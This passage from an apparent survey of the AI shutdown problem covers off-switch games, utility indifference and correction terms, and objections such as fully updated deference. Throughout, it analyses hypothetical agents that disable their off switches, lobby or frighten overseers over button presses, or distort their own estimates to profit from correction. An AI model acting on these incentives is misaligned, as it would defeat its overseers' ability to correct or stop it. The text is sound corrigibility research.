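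A fixed zero works here because her decision depends on what the plan is worth. In the model of Soares and colleagues, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues interpret it, the press is like a lightning strike, which is no more likely when the plan is bad. If she stopped the robot at random 40 per cent of the time, waiting would be worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, so the robot would do better to disable its switch and act, as we would expect from Theorem 1.

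Real people make mistakes, so suppose she makes the wrong decision with probability e, whatever the plan is worth. Waiting is then worth 6 − 10e, which is more than the 2 points from acting only if e is below 0.4. If the robot is 95 per cent sure that its plan is good, acting is worth 9 and waiting 9.5 − 10e, so it waits only if e is below 0.05. In this example, a robot that favours its plan lets her decide only if her error rate is lower than its estimate of the chance that the plan is bad.

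Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a more general condition. They assume that the robot's estimate of U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and that her mistakes become rarer as more is at stake. The robot waits when

σ² × S > |μ| × C

S measures how sharply the human's willingness to let the plan go ahead rises with the plan's value, averaged over the robot's beliefs. C is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot is more willing to wait for her decision when it is more uncertain, and less willing when it strongly believes that its plan is good or bad. Sometimes it should not wait at all. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery school alone should not offer the child an off switch.

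*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any beliefs the robot has and any pattern of human mistakes, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a robot with no uncertainty will not preserve its off switch when the person is imperfectly rational. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) brings the game closer to the original shutdown problem by having the person send a shutdown command as well as her preferences, and by letting the robot defer to her, block its shutdown or cause it.

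Designers can't make the robot safe simply by making it more uncertain about what the human wants, because a robot with no idea can't tell which plan to propose. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Uncertainty beyond that level reduced its usefulness more when it had more plans to choose from.

### When the robot knows something she doesn't

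The original off-switch game assumes the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and find that a robot may bypass even a perfectly rational person.

In one example, an AI helps a user delete files. The user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and the AI knows which version its code is written for. All four combinations are equally likely.

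| Her system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, she has to decide without knowing which code it has. Her best choice is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. If the AI instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, their average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75.

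She is better off when the AI sometimes skips the question, so it isn't acting against her here. But the example shows that an AI that wants to help her won't necessarily leave the decision to her. Obvious remedies can also make the AI defer less often. Garber and colleagues construct cases in which this happens when the person has more information or the AI has less. Letting the two exchange a limited amount of information can have the same effect.

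### When the robot has learned enough

Other objections concern what the robot learns from her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to a theorem that free information never makes a decision worse on average. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, replies that an AI might not defer, either because it doesn't value learning or because it isn't certain it would learn what people actually prefer. Conitzer adds that the approach requires people to judge well whether to switch an AI off, and then to do it. They might be tempted to let it run because they are benefiting from it.

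The most serious objection, which critics call the problem of fully updated deference, is that the robot may have a better option than asking. It could block the switch, keep watching people until it knew what they wanted, and then act on that. In the example with 10 points at stake, asking her is worth 5.5 if she makes mistakes 5 per cent of the time. Blocking the switch and learning first would be worth 6 if the robot could find out for itself, without losing any points, whether the plan is good.

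This could do harm if the robot ends up with the wrong answer. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a hypothetical robot whose method of learning is faulty. It has come to believe that people want the universe filled with paperclips, and it is unsure only about the colour. Its makers try to switch it off, arguing that they know their favourite colour and it doesn't. Once the robot finds out that the colour is red, it has no further reason to listen to them.

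The essay also reports an exchange between Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch paper, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the one on corrigibility. Russell answered that continuing to watch is itself a plan, so the robot should ask permission for it unless it is sure that watching is harmless. He also thought the robot could become certain of something terrible only if its designers had ruled out the truth from the start. Yudkowsky replied that the robot will stop deferring once it expects no more useful evidence, even if it isn't certain, and that it has a reason to protect itself now because it can foresee that moment. He thought any learning rule we currently know how to write would leave the robot with an estimate far from what people value.

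The essay concludes that the two disagree about whether the robot could end up with a wrong picture of human values that no evidence would correct. Russell's position is sound if the robot still considers the truth possible and its method of learning leads there. But people want an off switch partly in case the designers have made a mistake, and the mistake could be in that method. A robot's uncertainty about what people want protects them only while it still has something to learn from them, not once it has finished learning and reached the wrong conclusion.

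Carey reached a similar view from examples of programming errors. A robot that learns what people value has a reason to obey a shutdown command only if the command gives it information about which actions are valuable, and an error in its reward function can remove that reason. He argued that researchers should look for systems that obey under weaker assumptions. For example, designers might need to get only one small, verified module right, rather than all of the robot's initial beliefs about human values.

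## Making the value of shutdown follow the value of continuing

A fixed value for shutdown soon stops matching the value of continuing, because an agent's prospects change while it runs. Armstrong's general proposal instead takes whatever utility function the AI already has and adjusts the value of shutdown to match the utility the AI would expect if the shutdown failed.

### One average for everything

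In 2010 Armstrong first tried a simple rule. It calculates the AI's average utility, weighted by probability, across all the possible worlds in which the explosives go off, and again across all those in which they don't. It then adds the difference to the utility of every explosion world, which makes the two averages equal.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom found a counterexample with four equally likely worlds. The AI's utility is 2 in one world without an explosion, 0 in the other, and 0 in both worlds with an explosion. The averages are 1 without an explosion and 0 with one, so the rule adds 1 to each explosion world. Suppose the AI then learns that only the world worth 2 and one of the explosion worlds are still possible. It expects 2 if it survives and 1 if it doesn't, so it has a reason to disarm the explosives. If the only remaining world without an explosion were instead the one worth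 0, the AI would expect 0 if it survived and 1 if it didn't, so it would have a reason to set them off.

Armstrong gave a reader a more concrete case, an AI that may or may not have a backup copy. Surviving is worth 2 to it either way. An explosion is worth 2 if the backup exists and 0 if it doesn't. The rule adds 1 to the value of an explosion in both cases, making them worth 3 and 1, so the AI starts out indifferent. Once it learns it has no backup, it prefers to survive.

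The designers could have the AI recalculate the correction each time it learns something new. Armstrong opposed this because the AI's utility function would then keep changing in ways the AI could predict. The AI might avoid certain information if staying ignorant better served its current goals.

### Matching worlds that share a history

Armstrong also considered pairing each explosion world with one particular world in which the AI survives. But the two go on diverging after the explosion, and he saw no obvious way to decide which world of successful domination corresponds to which world of rubble. He therefore grouped worlds by their past. Armstrong's 2010 report uses these symbols:

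- X is the shutdown event. X = 1 means that the explosives go off, and X = 0 that they don't.
- u is the AI's original utility function, and v is the corrected one.
- E is a group of worlds with exactly the same history up to X. (In the earlier table of plans, E stood for the explosion.)
- E1 is the part of the group in which X = 1, and E0 is the part in which X = 0.
- U(E1) and U(E0) are the expected values of u, given that the AI is in that part.

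The corrected utility is

v = u − U(E1) + U(E0) for worlds in E1

v = u for all other worlds

Every world in E1 receives the same correction, so the expected value of v there is U(E1) − U(E1) + U(E0), which is U(E0). The formula changes nothing in E0, so the expected value of v is U(E0) there too, and the AI is indifferent between E0 and E1.

Worlds in the same group look identical to the AI until X happens, so anything it learns before then rules out the whole group or none of it. Such information can no longer make the values of shutdown and continued operation unequal, so the AI makes the same decisions before X whatever the probability that the explosives will work.

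In Bostrom's example, the AI's news separates two histories, each with one world of each kind:

| World | Original utility | One average for everything | Matched by history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good news, no explosion | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Good news, explosion | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Bad news, no explosion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bad news, explosion | 0 | 1 | 0 |

After good news the AI now compares 2 with 2, and after bad news 0 with 0.

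The formula also preserves the AI's preferences about how the explosion turns out. Suppose within one history, surviving is worth 10, and an explosion is equally likely to be worth 4 (if a backup survives) or 0 (if none does). Then U(E1) is 2 and the correction is 8, so the explosion worlds become worth 12 and 8. Their average is 10, the same as surviving, but the AI still prefers the world with the backup.

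Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, gives a more direct alternative for cases where designers can describe a world as a list of physical variables that includes X. Each shutdown world then has a twin that differs only in X, and is assigned the twin's utility. He thought that correcting the utilities of whole groups of worlds might be easier in practice. The groups don't have to correspond to exact histories, as long as twins are in the same group and nothing the AI learns before X changes the relative probabilities of the worlds within a group.

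### Histories the AI can't yet tell apart

People could hardly sort all possible worlds by history, and the AI won't be able to do it perfectly at first. Armstrong showed that a rough sorting is enough to start. Suppose two histories are equally likely, continuing is worth 10 in one and 4 in the other, and an explosion is worth 0 in both. An AI that can't tell them apart can add 7 to the explosion worlds of both. When it learns to distinguish them, it replaces the 7 with 10 and 4, which still average 7, so its earlier calculations for the pair remain correct. The AI has worked out the function v in more detail without changing it.

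This works only if the explosives are equally reliable in both histories. If they had a 90 per cent chance of going off in the better history and 10 per cent in the worse one, the corrected explosion worlds would average 9.4 and the others 4.6. This is one reason Armstrong wanted X to be something like a quantum measurement, whose probability stays constant. Overseers could then check the AI with only a crude version of its utility function, because the two averages should match for any set of histories the overseers can recognise.

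### Two goals and a correction term

Soares and colleagues adapted the idea to their button model, writing a1 for the agent's first action. Armstrong's formula corrects a single utility function. Theirs joins the normal goal U_N to the separate shutdown goal U_S:

U = U_N if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + f(a1) if somebody does

The correction term is

f(a1) = E[U_N | no press; a1] − E[U_S | press; a1]

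The expectations are those of an agent that has taken action a1. The first part of f is a bonus equal to the value the agent would have expected to achieve if nobody had pressed the button. The second part is a penalty equal to the value the agent expects to get from U_S by shutting down.

The example from the previous section shows why the agent needs both the bonus and the penalty. Normal operation is again worth 100 points, manipulation loses the agent 1 point, and the chances of a press are the same. Suppose U_S gives 5 points for shutting down after a press and none for continuing. If the agent leaves the button alone, the bonus is 100 and the penalty is 5, so f is 95.

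| Added to U_S | Leave alone | Prevent | Provoke | The agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 52.5 | 89.6 | 14.4 | Prevent |
| Penalty only | 50 | 89.1 | 9.9 | Prevent |
| Bonus only | 102.5 | 99.5 | 103.5 | Provoke |
| Bonus and penalty | 100 | 99 | 99 | Leave alone |

With the bonus alone, a press is worth 105 to an agent that has left the button alone, because it gets the 5 points on top of its lost earnings. With both terms, the chance of a press no longer affects the score. Manipulation lowers the score by exactly the points it uses, so the agent leaves the button alone as long as manipulation uses any points at all. If it used 0.01 points instead of 1, the scores would be 100, 99.99 and 99.99.

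The balance also holds after an unexpected gain. If continuing becomes worth 150, the bonus rises to 150 and the scores become 150, 149 and 149. In a setting with many actions and observations, f needs a bonus and a penalty for every partial history. Soares and colleagues leave this complication out of their three-step model.

### What the correction guarantees

Soares and colleagues prove three results about an agent with this utility function. Theorem 3 states that an agent that sees a press will choose the action with the highest expected U_S. The correction f depends only on the agent's first action, which it has already taken, so f adds the same amount to every remaining option. In the example, shutting down is worth 5 + 95 = 100 and carrying on is worth 0 + 95 = 95. Because f doesn't affect the agent's choice after a press, the definition isn't circular, even though calculating f requires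 knowing what that choice will be.

Theorem 4 concerns the first action. If one action has a higher expected U_N than another, given that nobody presses the button, the agent prefers it. To prove this, take the expected utility if somebody does press:

E[U_S | press; a1] + E[U_N | no press; a1] − E[U_S | press; a1] = E[U_N | no press; a1]

The terms in U_S cancel, leaving the expected value of U_N if nobody presses the button. The agent's expected utility is therefore the same whether or not the button is pressed, so it doesn't depend on the probability of a press. The agent won't give up any U_N to change that probability.

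Theorem 5 follows almost immediately. When choosing its first action, the agent behaves exactly like one that pursues U_N and believes nobody will press the button. If nobody presses it, the agent continues to behave like a U_N agent.

The formula has problems that these theorems don't cover. Soares and colleagues point out that the agent can still gain by managing the news, which means arranging for bad luck to coincide with a button press. Since the terms in U_S cancel, the agent will also give up nothing to preserve its ability to shut down.

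### What shutdown is compared with

*Utility indifference and infinite improbability drives*, a post by Benja Fallenstein listed in *Forum digest corrigibility utility indifference and related control ideas* (2015), notes that the formula in *Corrigibility* doesn't exactly reflect Armstrong's approach, and that Armstrong's approach avoids the exact problem stated in *Corrigibility*.

In Armstrong's account, pressing the button sends a signal along a wire, and a random event, X, either lets the signal through or, very rarely, blocks it. Armstrong therefore compares a press that works with a press that fails, whereas Soares and colleagues compare a press with no press.

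The difference matters when people press the button for a reason. Suppose they press it mainly on bad days, when continuing would be worth 60, and leave it alone on days when continuing is worth 100. Armstrong's formula makes shutdown on a bad day worth 60, the value of continuing that same day after a failed signal. The formula of Soares and colleagues makes it worth 100, so their agent gains if people press the button on bad days.

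### Would the AI blow itself up?

Readers of Armstrong's proposal often objected that an AI that doesn't mind being destroyed would destroy itself. One of them imagined an AI that gets 10 points for either curing cancer or being blown up. It has an 80 per cent chance of finding a cure, so trying to find one is worth an expected 8 points. But it has a 90 per cent chance of frightening its overseers into setting off the explosives, which is worth an expected 9, so it tries to look dangerous instead.

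The objection holds for any formula that gives the explosion a fixed value equal to that of success. It also applies to Armstrong's four-outcome illustration, where making sure the explosives go off would score 100 and open defection only 99.

Matching by history removes the incentive to provoke an explosion. The explosion is now worth whatever the AI could expect at that moment if the explosives failed. If the AI has been working on the cure and its chances are still 80 per cent, an explosion is worth 8, the same as carrying on. If it has spent its time frightening people and its chances of a cure have fallen to 70 per cent, an explosion is worth 7. Provocation lowers the value it can expect by a point, whether or not the explosion happens.

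Another reader thought that the AI would treat destruction as equal to its best alternative and choose between them by tossing a coin. It would then have a more than 99 per cent chance of destroying itself within seven decisions. His example was an AI that could make 1,000 paperclips and provoke its operators into destroying it, or make 999, survive and make 2 more. He scored both plans at 1,001.

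Armstrong replied that the first plan must also count the 2 paperclips the AI would make if the explosives failed, which raises its score to 1,002. The AI therefore misbehaves openly, but for one extra paperclip, and it gains nothing from the explosion. It also leaves the explosives in place if removing them has a 50 per cent chance of losing a paperclip, because removing them would then score 1,001.5.

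He conceded that if removing them had no downside, the two plans would tie and the AI's tie-breaking rule would decide. The same is true of provoking the overseers. The formula gives the AI no reason to blow itself up, but also no reason to avoid it when the options tie exactly.

### Replacing a goal

Shutdown is an extreme way of correcting an agent. Its makers might prefer to give it a better goal and let it continue, and the agent would normally resist that too. Armstrong extended his formula to this case. The agent pursues utility u until a signal tells it to switch to v, and a random event has a tiny chance of blocking the signal for good. When the switch goes through, the agent's utility becomes

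v − E(v | switch) + E(u | switch blocked) + C

where C collects the constants left over from earlier switches. Suppose an agent makes paperclips and expects to make 100 of them if the switch fails. If it succeeds, the agent expects to make 30 staples instead. Its new utility is the number of staples, minus 30, plus 100. On average this comes to 100, so the agent gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the switch. After the switch it still has a reason to work hard, because 35 staples would give it 105.

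Armstrong proves that such an agent acts only on u before the switch and only on v after it. For example, it doesn't stockpile wire for the staples, because a stockpile that raised its expected output from 30 staples to 50 would also raise the penalty by 20.

This lack of foresight can be wasteful. Suppose the agent can make 5 extra paperclips now, or wait and make 8 after the switch. It waits, because its bonus counts the paperclips it would have made if the switch had failed. But after the switch it cares only about staples, so it never makes the 8. It would also destroy the wire it will soon need to gain a fraction of a paperclip today. Armstrong called this a feature of the method, since indifference requires it, but accepted that people might not want it.

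### Compensation in terms of rewards

The same idea works for agents that learn from rewards. Such an agent follows a policy, a rule that selects its action in each situation. Armstrong (2017), in *Indifference and compensatory rewards*, treats all the indifference methods as payments to the agent for a change. If it moves from reward R0 and policy π0 to reward R1 and policy π1, the payment is

V(R0 | π0) − V(R1 | π1)

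where V is the agent's own estimate of the reward it will receive. When people change only the policy, some learning methods need no payment, because they estimate the value of actions in a way that doesn't depend on the policy the agent is following. The two terms are then equal.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, define the bonus more precisely as the most the agent could have earned under the old reward from the change onwards. The penalty is still what the agent's own policy will earn under the new reward. They prove that, with this correction, the best policy is to maximise the old reward until the change and the new reward afterwards.

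One example is a robot at a concert that gives wristbands to adults and later serves drinks to anyone wearing one. Half the visitors are adults, and a visitor's appearance correctly shows whether they are an adult two times out of three. A person catches 1 per cent of the robot's wrong wristband decisions by checking the visitor's identity, and the robot loses a point for each one caught. It gains a point for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband.

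| Policy | Wristbands alone | Wristbands and drinks |
|---|---|---|
| Give wristbands to visitors who look adult | −0.003 | 0.497 |
| Give wristbands to everyone | −0.005 | 0.990 |

These are average points per visitor. Without a correction, the robot gives everyone a wristband so that it can serve more drinks. The corrective reward cancels the points the robot expects from drinks, so only the points in the middle column affect how it hands out wristbands, and the robot goes back to judging by appearance. It still earns a point for each drink once it starts serving them.

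However, the correction is not stable, because the agent would neither gain nor lose expected reward by deleting it. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest reducing the penalty by a small fraction, which they expect to make the correction more stable while probably leaving the agent's behaviour unchanged. But the agent would then no longer be exactly indifferent. With a reduction of 1 per cent, the paperclip agent would expect 100.3 with the switch and 100 without it, so it would have a slight reason to cause the switch.

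### Who calculates the correction

All these compensatory rewards depend on the agent's own estimates, so an agent that can alter its estimates can alter its reward. *Double indifference is better indifference* describes how an agent that knows a switch is coming gains by changing its estimator to overrate the old goal and underrate the new one. If the paperclip agent raised its estimate of 100 paperclips to 120 and lowered its estimate of 30 staples to 20, it could expect 30 − 20 + 120 = 130 from the switch, and would no longer be indifferent to it. The agent has to rely on the same estimator afterwards, so it wouldn't ruin the estimator completely, but it could still distort it.

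The post proposes another layer of compensation. When the agent changes its estimator, it receives a reward that cancels the effect of the change on its future compensation but lets the agent keep any benefit from estimating more accurately. This layer is unnecessary if the agent expects each new estimator to agree, on average, with the one it replaces.

Armstrong's *Indifference multiple changes multiple agents* extends the method to several changes and several agents, using a formalism he developed with Henrik Åslund. One reader objected that an agent joining the system later could break the indifference of the agents already in it.

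*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) uses a related construction for agents whose makers may want to update them. The agent predicts the reward it would receive if it could prevent an update without a penalty, and this prediction determines its reward for accepting the update. The prediction is myopic, meaning that it ignores later rewards. Here too the value of being corrected follows the value of continuing, but the agent itself has to report the value of continuing.

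## Whether such a utility can be coherently specified

Designers can simply assign the same utility to an explosion and to control, as Armstrong told the commenter who could not imagine the two being worth the same. But his general formula calculates some utilities from others, so it can fail in ways that a list of utilities can't. It may require inputs that nobody has, depend on its own result, or give different results at different times. These possible failures need separate answers because a formula that isn't circular, for example, can still divide by zero.

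### Editing a function nobody fully understands

The formula starts from the AI's original utility function, u, so someone must be able to read and change u. In *Trapping AIs via utility indifference*, Armstrong (2012) considered two conditions necessary and sufficient for the method. Designers must be able to modify the AI's utility in this way, and they must be able to identify the event X.

A commenter in 2010 had argued that designers would never be in that position. If they could calculate an outcome's utility with a separate piece of code, they wouldn't need an AI. They could build an oracle that predicts the result of each possible action, run their code on the predictions and take the highest-scoring action. The commenter concluded that the values of any AI worth building must be spread across a huge number of inputs and internal calculations, with no obvious place to add a correction.

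This argument undermines itself, because a machine that predicts the results of its actions, scores them and picks the best is an expected-utility maximiser, even if its builders don't call it one. Its scoring code is a separate utility function, and Armstrong's formula would apply to it.

Another commenter objected that defining concepts such as "control", "cooperating" and "human" might take something as complex as a brain, and that the correction would be at least as complex as the function it corrects. Armstrong replied that he had used those concepts only in his introductory example, and the general formula doesn't contain them.

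To see why, suppose u is a program that takes a description of a world and returns a number, and a designer can't follow how it works. She runs it on a thousand worlds in which the detonator fails, and on a thousand worlds with the same history in which it works, sampling both in proportion to the AI's own probabilities. The average scores are 73 and 12, so she adds 61 to the score of every world in the second group. The AI is now approximately indifferent to whether the detonator works within that history, but she still doesn't know which possible world it would aim for.

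The premise is coherent, but it assumes that people build the AI with a separable utility function, which the designer can run as a sealed program. She also needs access to the AI's probabilities to calculate the average utilities.

### Which values to equate

One reader of the 2010 proposal pointed out that control covers a huge number of possible plots, with different results and different chances of success. Destruction also covers many outcomes, with or without a surviving backup. The reader asked which of these outcomes should have equal value.

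In a related objection, the commenter expected the AI to revise the explosion's value once it noticed how much future utility it would lose by being destroyed, since an AI in control achieves more as the years go by. Armstrong replied that the AI would lose no utility, because the explosion's value equals the future utility the AI expects from staying in control. If it expects another 100 points over the coming century, the explosion's value already includes all 100.

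A different misunderstanding appears in *What is the mathematical implementation of indifference?*, where a commenter took Armstrong to be giving destruction a special value equal to every other utility. On this reading, if the AI thinks of an outcome worth 751, being destroyed is also worth 751. No number can behave like this, because if destruction were equal in value to both an outcome worth 751 and one worth 10, those two outcomes would be equal to each other, and the AI would be indifferent between all outcomes.

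Armstrong's formula gives destruction and survival equal value only within a single history, so destruction can be worth 751 in one history and 10 in another without contradiction.

The phrase "the value of continuing" is still ambiguous, since it could mean the value the agent will in fact achieve or the most it could achieve. These are the same for an agent that always takes the best action, as most of the formal work assumes. But suppose flawless operation would be worth 100 and the agent expects its own mistakes to reduce that by 8. If the designers set the value of shutdown at 100, the agent has a reason to seek shutdown, because it expects only 92 from continuing. To make it indifferent, they have to set the value of shutdown at 92. They must also decide whether to compare shutdown with a button press that fails or with no press at all. Each choice gives a definite pair of values to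 equate, but the word "indifference" doesn't specify which pair to use.

### The chess exchange

In 2012 a commenter called Dmytry asked Armstrong how his method would work on an actual program. Dmytry's example was a chess program that assigns 1 to a win, 0 to a draw and −1 to a loss. Early in the game, the opponent attacks its queen. Dmytry asked how someone could edit the program so that it is indifferent to moving the queen to safety but still plays to win.

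Armstrong answered that the program should estimate the expected utility of moving the queen and of leaving it. If it leaves the queen, it receives the difference as a one-off bonus and then plays on normally. If moving the queen is worth 0.6 and leaving it is worth −0.8, the bonus is 1.4, which raises the value of leaving it to 0.6, the same as moving it. With the bonus, a win is worth 2.4, a draw 1.4 and a loss 0.4. The gaps between these values haven't changed, so the program still tries to win.

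Dmytry objected that a practical chess program never calculates those two expected utilities. It searches perhaps ten moves ahead, and early in a game it finds no wins or losses there. Instead, it uses the rule that players who are ahead in material tend to win, and picks moves aimed at being ahead in material ten moves later. The program gets from its final goal to a strategy without estimating how any single move affects the result. Similarly, when Dmytry wrote graphics software, he could tell which changes would make the images more accurate without calculating how accurate they would be.

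Such a program doesn't contain the numbers that Armstrong wanted to make equal. Someone could edit its material count instead, but a program that understood its final goal would realise that the edit would make it lose the game.

Armstrong replied that the designers should edit the final goal and let the program find its own shortcuts. Suppose they want it to be indifferent about its third move. They choose a default third move, D, and call the move it actually plays Z. The new utility is

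V = U − EU(Z) + EU(D)

where U is the original utility and EU is its expected value after the move in brackets. The program could then adopt the strategy of playing anything for three moves and going for material after that. Armstrong said that this would maximise V without the program ever calculating EU(Z). Strictly, the formula neutralises only the third move, because the first two still affect how much the default move is worth, but he could have added similar terms for those.

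Dmytry asked why playing three random moves would be any better than going for material from the start. Armstrong said it wouldn't be, since the two strategies would tie. The edit would make a difference only if the program's utility also depended on something outside the game. The program would then play any of the neutralised moves in return for a small gain elsewhere.

Dmytry's other objection was that V is "ill defined in a screwy self referential way". He could write a short program that takes a chess position and returns the legal moves or, if the game is over, the result. That program would completely define U without mentioning the player. But EU(Z) depends on how well the AI will play after making move Z, so the AI's conclusions about its own play would become part of the goal it was playing for.

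Armstrong denied this. He said that V was well defined without reference to the AI, and that the only self-reference was the usual one, in which an agent has to predict its own future actions. He accepted that V might make these predictions harder or more necessary, but thought this would be trivial for a superintelligence.

Each of them was partly right. EU(Z) depends on who we assume plays the rest of the game. In a position that a perfect player would draw and this program would lose, EU(Z) is 0 if we assume perfect play and −1 if we assume the program's own play. V refers to the AI in the second case, so Armstrong's denial was too strong. But a definition that refers to the AI is circular only if the bonus changes the play used to calculate the bonus. Once the program has made its third move, nothing it does changes the bonus, so it plays the rest of the game exactly as it would have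 played for U.

Dmytry's practical point still holds despite this answer. He compared the plan to making his software draw pink clouds by editing the standard model of particle physics, and a change to a program's official goal may indeed never affect the shortcuts that control its behaviour. V is also harder to check than U, because anyone can see who won a finished game, but confirming that the bonus should have been 1.4 requires working out how the game would have gone after a different move.

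### Calculating the correction without a circle

Soares and colleagues faced the same apparent circularity in their button model, and avoided it by letting the correction f depend on the agent's first action but not on its last. One can therefore do the calculation in order, with no step using the result of a later one. For each possible first action, one finds the last action with the highest U_S and subtracts its U_S value from what the agent would expect from U_N if nobody pressed the button. The difference is f, and one can then compare the first actions.

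A correction that depended on the agent's last action could have no consistent value. Suppose U_S gives 5 points for shutting down after a press and 0 for carrying on, and the correction adds 10 points for carrying on, but only if the person calculating it expects the agent to shut down. If she expects the agent to shut down, carrying on is worth 10 points and shutting down 5, so it carries on. If she expects it to carry on, carrying on is worth 0 and shutting down 5, so it shuts down. Her expectation is wrong either way. The formula of Soares and colleagues rules out such cases.

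A real agent takes many actions, and people might press the button after any of them. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) worked out a version for this setting and tested it in a simulation where an agent runs a car factory for 25 steps. In each step, the agent can build ten petrol cars, worth 2 points each, or ten electric cars, worth 1 point each. At the end of the sixth step, people decide that they want no more petrol cars and press the button. After that, each petrol car is worth −2 points. The agent can also build nine petrol cars in a step and use the remaining capacity to lobby people to press the button earlier or later.

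Without a correction, the agent lobbied to delay the button press. Holtman could stop this by raising the value of an electric car after the press to exactly 2 points. At 1.5 points the agent still lobbied for a delay, and at 2.5 it lobbied for an earlier press. The designers would have to find the right value before they switched the agent on, because if people chose it when they pressed the button, the agent could lobby them about it.

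In Holtman's version, the agent itself calculates the correction at the moment of the press:

f = (value of following the old goal from here on) − (value of following the new goal from here on)

Each value is the total reward the agent would earn by taking its best actions until the factory closes. After a press at the end of step 6, the agent has 19 steps left. It would earn 20 points per step under the old goal and 10 under the new one, so f is 19 × (20 − 10) = 190, ignoring Holtman's discount on later rewards.

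| | Press after step 6 | Lobby once, press after step 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the press | 120 | 138 |
| After the press | 190 | 180 |
| Total without correction | 310 | 318 |
| Correction | 190 | 180 |
| Total with correction | 500 | 498 |

Without the correction, lobbying gains the agent 8 points. With the correction, lobbying gains it nothing and loses it the 2 points it would have earned from the missing petrol car. In the simulations, the corrected agent didn't lobby at any of the five levels of lobbying power that Holtman reported.

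The longer sequence doesn't make the formula circular again. The agent receives f once, when people press the button. Each of the two values in the formula belongs to an agent that follows a single goal from then on, so neither includes f. One can calculate both before working out what the full agent will do.

Holtman's agent predicts the future perfectly, however, because it runs a copy of the simulated world. An agent that has to estimate the two values will get them slightly wrong. The definition would still be coherent, but how close the agent came to indifference would depend on how accurate its estimates were.

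### A changing utility or a changing utility function

Armstrong rejected the simplest way of keeping the two values equal, which is to update the value of being stopped whenever the AI learns something. He argued that other people could exploit such an AI. One way to exploit an agent is a money pump, a series of trades that it accepts individually but that together leave it poorer with nothing in return. *Why you must maximize expected utility* repeats an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which an agent pays a penny at 11:59 to swap option A for option B, then pays another penny at 12:01 to swap back.

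The commenter who had suggested the updating didn't see how this could apply to an off switch. An agent may reasonably want one thing before somebody presses a button and another thing afterwards. A woman may have no use for toys before she has a child and want them later, without any change in her utility function. Besides, a money pump needs repeated trades, and an AI makes no trades once it is off.

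Armstrong answered that he was worried about a utility function that changed with every new piece of information, not about a single button press. It was as if someone could repeatedly make the woman pregnant and then not pregnant, and buy or sell the toys each time. Anyone who controlled what the AI learned could do the equivalent.

Armstrong and the commenter had been using "utility" differently. The commenter meant a fixed rule under which being stopped is always worth as much as the agent expects from not being stopped. The resulting value changes with the agent's prospects, just as a lottery ticket's value changes when somebody announces the first winning digit. Armstrong had meant that the rule itself would change. He apologised for the confusion but maintained that designers still had to match outcomes that share a history.

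This difference can make an agent exploitable. Suppose an AI will receive either good or bad news, with equal probability. Continuing will be worth 10 after good news and 4 after bad, and the explosives have an even chance of going off in either case. Before the news, an AI that keeps a single running value for the explosion sets it at 7.

A trader offers to change the setup so that the explosives almost always go off after bad news and almost never after good news. By the AI's current values, the new setup is worth nearly 8.5 (half of 10 plus half of 7). The present setup is worth 7, so the AI will give up nearly 1.5 points for the change. But if the bad news comes, the AI lowers the value of an explosion to 4. The change was therefore worth nothing on average, and the trader can make the same offer before the next piece of news.

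An AI with the matched rule would refuse. From the beginning, it values an explosion at 10 after good news and at 4 after bad news, so it expects 7 with or without the rearrangement. When the news arrives, the value it expects changes but its utility function stays the same.

### The charge of dynamic inconsistency

Arbital reports an argument by Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein that seems to show no version can avoid the problem. They considered a correction equal to the most the agent could expect from its normal goal minus the most it could expect from its shutdown goal. This correction has to change in an agent that makes decisions over time, and they argued that the agent must then have one of two faults.

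In one case, the agent uses today's correction to judge what happens tomorrow. Suppose carrying on is worth 100 today and shutting down is worth 5, so the correction is 95. The agent knows that a windfall will soon raise the value of carrying on to 150. Tomorrow it will recalculate the correction as 145 and will not mind being stopped. But under today's correction, being stopped tomorrow is worth only 5 + 95 = 100. If the chance of a button press is one half, today's agent expects 125 if its later self leaves the button alone and 150 if its later self blocks it. It would therefore give up nearly 25 points today to ensure that its later self blocks the button. The agent is dynamically inconsistent, meaning that its present preferences conflict with those it knows it will have later.

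In the other case, the designers write all the future corrections into the utility function from the start. Today's agent then values a press after the windfall at 5 + 145 = 150, the same as its later self will, so the two don't conflict. Arbital objects that this agent has no incentive to do well at the shutdown goal, because any loss in performance there raises the correction by the same amount.

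An agent can neglect its shutdown goal and still be consistent. This neglect may be a serious fault, but the fault is in what the agent cares about. The charge of incoherence therefore applies only to the version that recalculates the correction without planning for the recalculation. Arbital attributes the formula to Armstrong's 2010 report, but that report has only one utility function and fixes the correction for each history in advance, so it avoids the inconsistency.

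Armstrong later relaxed the requirement for a single utility function. In *Motivated Value Selection*, he adapted the idea to agents that change their utility functions. Such an agent can remain consistent because it knows it will be compensated for the change, so beforehand it has nothing to gain by preventing it.

### The probabilities inside the formula

In ordinary decision theory, an agent's utilities are separate from its probabilities, so it can change its mind about what is likely without changing what it wants. Armstrong's corrected utility v depends on the agent's probabilities, because the two terms that correct the value of an explosion, U(E1) and U(E0), are averages weighted by probability. Two AIs that start with the same u but different beliefs will therefore end up with different versions of v.

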